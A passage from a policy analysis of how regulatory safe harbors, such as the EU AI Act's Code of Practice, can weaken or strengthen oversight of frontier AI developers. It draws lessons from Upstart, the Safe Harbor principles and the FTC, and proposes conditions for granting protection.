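Much of this arrangement worked. The letter was public, covered a named law, had an end date and required Upstart to hand over data, and the Bureau kept its power to investigate. But Upstart gave up the protection as soon as it hindered improvements to its product. Frontier developers change their models more often than Upstart did, and would probably give up such protection too unless a regulator could review changes within days or weeks.

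### How protection can weaken a regulator

A safe harbor sets a minimum, and the deterrence model explains why companies might do no more than it requires. The older programs show that the minimum can also fall in practice while the written rules stay the same. For example, the Safe Harbor principles required a way to resolve disputes, but most members lacked a proper one and still kept their protection.

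Capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the companies it supervises, is a particular concern in the EU because the AI Office has so many roles. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and also produces the codes and guidelines that interpret them. If a signatory followed the Code faithfully and its model still caused a disaster, the Office would have to consider whether its own Code was at fault, which few institutions are good at doing.

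Regulators can be captured while acting in good faith. Officials who talk with a company every month come to see its problems as the company does, and may believe that a formal request would damage a productive relationship. Virkkunen's explanation for leaving some companies out of the August round is consistent with both sensible targeting and early capture. Publishing separate counts of formal requests to signatories and non-signatories would help outsiders tell the difference.

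Regulators also have reasons to avoid reversing an assurance, because doing so means admitting a mistake, risking a lawsuit and discouraging other companies from asking for one. Ireland's defense of Apple and the FTC's 20-year wait before removing a supervisory program both suggest that regulators are reluctant to reverse themselves. Neither case proves that the earlier assurance was the reason, since Ireland also had investors to think about and the FTC had a small staff.

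### How it can strengthen one

One argument that these protections strengthen enforcement is that they give regulators information. Signatories often send the AI Office their frameworks and Model Reports before anything has gone wrong. Upstart's letter brought in data in a similar way. According to an earlier Euractiv report, OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack, but the AI Act required it to, so the notification can't count as a benefit of signing.

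Specific promises make breaches easier to prove. If a company's framework commits it to an outside cyberattack test before release, an inspector can ask for the test report. Written commitments also help whistleblowers, who can compare them with what happened without having to work out what the Act requires. The FTC's case against Google shows how useful a public promise can be when the underlying law requires little.

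A common format also saves staff time. Suppose the AI Office's 36 evaluators can spend half their time, or 216 person-months a year, reviewing providers' safety documents. A review takes 10 person-months if the company uses its own format and 6 if it follows the Code. Reviewing 20 companies would take 200 person-months if they all used their own formats, but 140 if 15 of them followed the Code. The 60 person-months saved would be enough to review six more companies that use their own formats.

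The staff time these protections save strengthens enforcement only if the AI Office spends it on enforcement. Under the old competition-law system, voluntary filings absorbed staff time instead. To prevent this, the AI Office could reserve a fixed share of its evaluators for companies and risks it chooses itself.

On the evidence so far, the Code probably strengthens enforcement somewhat, because it gives a small regulator documents and commitments that it would otherwise have to obtain from one company at a time. This depends heavily on the Commission continuing to investigate signatories when their accounts are inadequate.

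### Conditions for granting protection

The failures in the older programs suggest several conditions that a regulator should attach to any protection for AI developers. The EU already meets some of them.

| Condition | What happened without it | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful disclosure | Hundreds of companies falsely claimed Safe Harbor membership | Fines for misleading replies to formal requests; the Commission can reverse an exemption based on misleading facts |
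| An end date | Ireland's 1991 ruling applied for 16 years | None for an exemption |
| Publication | Apple's rulings stayed out of public view | The list of signatories is public, but no classification decisions are |
| Revocation | The FTC took 20 years to remove a failing supervisor | The Commission can reverse an exemption after a substantial change |
| Intact investigation powers | The 2000 decision limited national data protection authorities | No exception for signatories |
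| Checks by someone the company doesn't pay | TRUSTe skipped over 1,000 annual reviews | The AI Office can test models itself, with a small staff |

Regulators need incentives as well as penalties to get truthful disclosure. Givati's argument implies that companies with something to hide will not come forward if doing so only makes an investigation more likely. A regulator could promise a fixed reduction in any fine for a weakness that a developer reports before release and fixes on schedule. It should keep the right to investigate, because the developer's report may leave out the worst part.

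A one-year protection could outlast several versions of a model, so it would be better for protection to end after a year or when the model passes a stated test score, whichever comes first. To avoid repeating the Upstart experience, the regulator should also commit to reviewing proposed changes quickly and allow minor changes in the meantime.

A regulator has to be able to withhold trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish who has protection, what it covers, when it ends and the main reasons for granting it. This would let competitors and researchers object, as the Student Borrower Protection Center did with Upstart.

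If the developer told the truth, revocation should normally apply only to future conduct. If it also covered past conduct, the protection would be worth too little to attract anyone, and the regulator would lose the information that comes with it. A developer that misled the regulator should lose the protection for past conduct too. In either case, the regulator must be able to demand immediate safety measures, because a developer's good faith doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

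Investigation powers are the most important condition to protect, because the regulator needs them to discover when any of the other conditions has failed. The regulator also has to use them. It could choose a few protected companies at random each year and test their models thoroughly, whether or not anyone has complained. With about 20 signatories, four random checks a year would give each company a 20% chance of being selected in a given year and a 67% chance of being selected at least once in five years. That is modest, but far more scrutiny than most members of the Safe Harbor ever faced.
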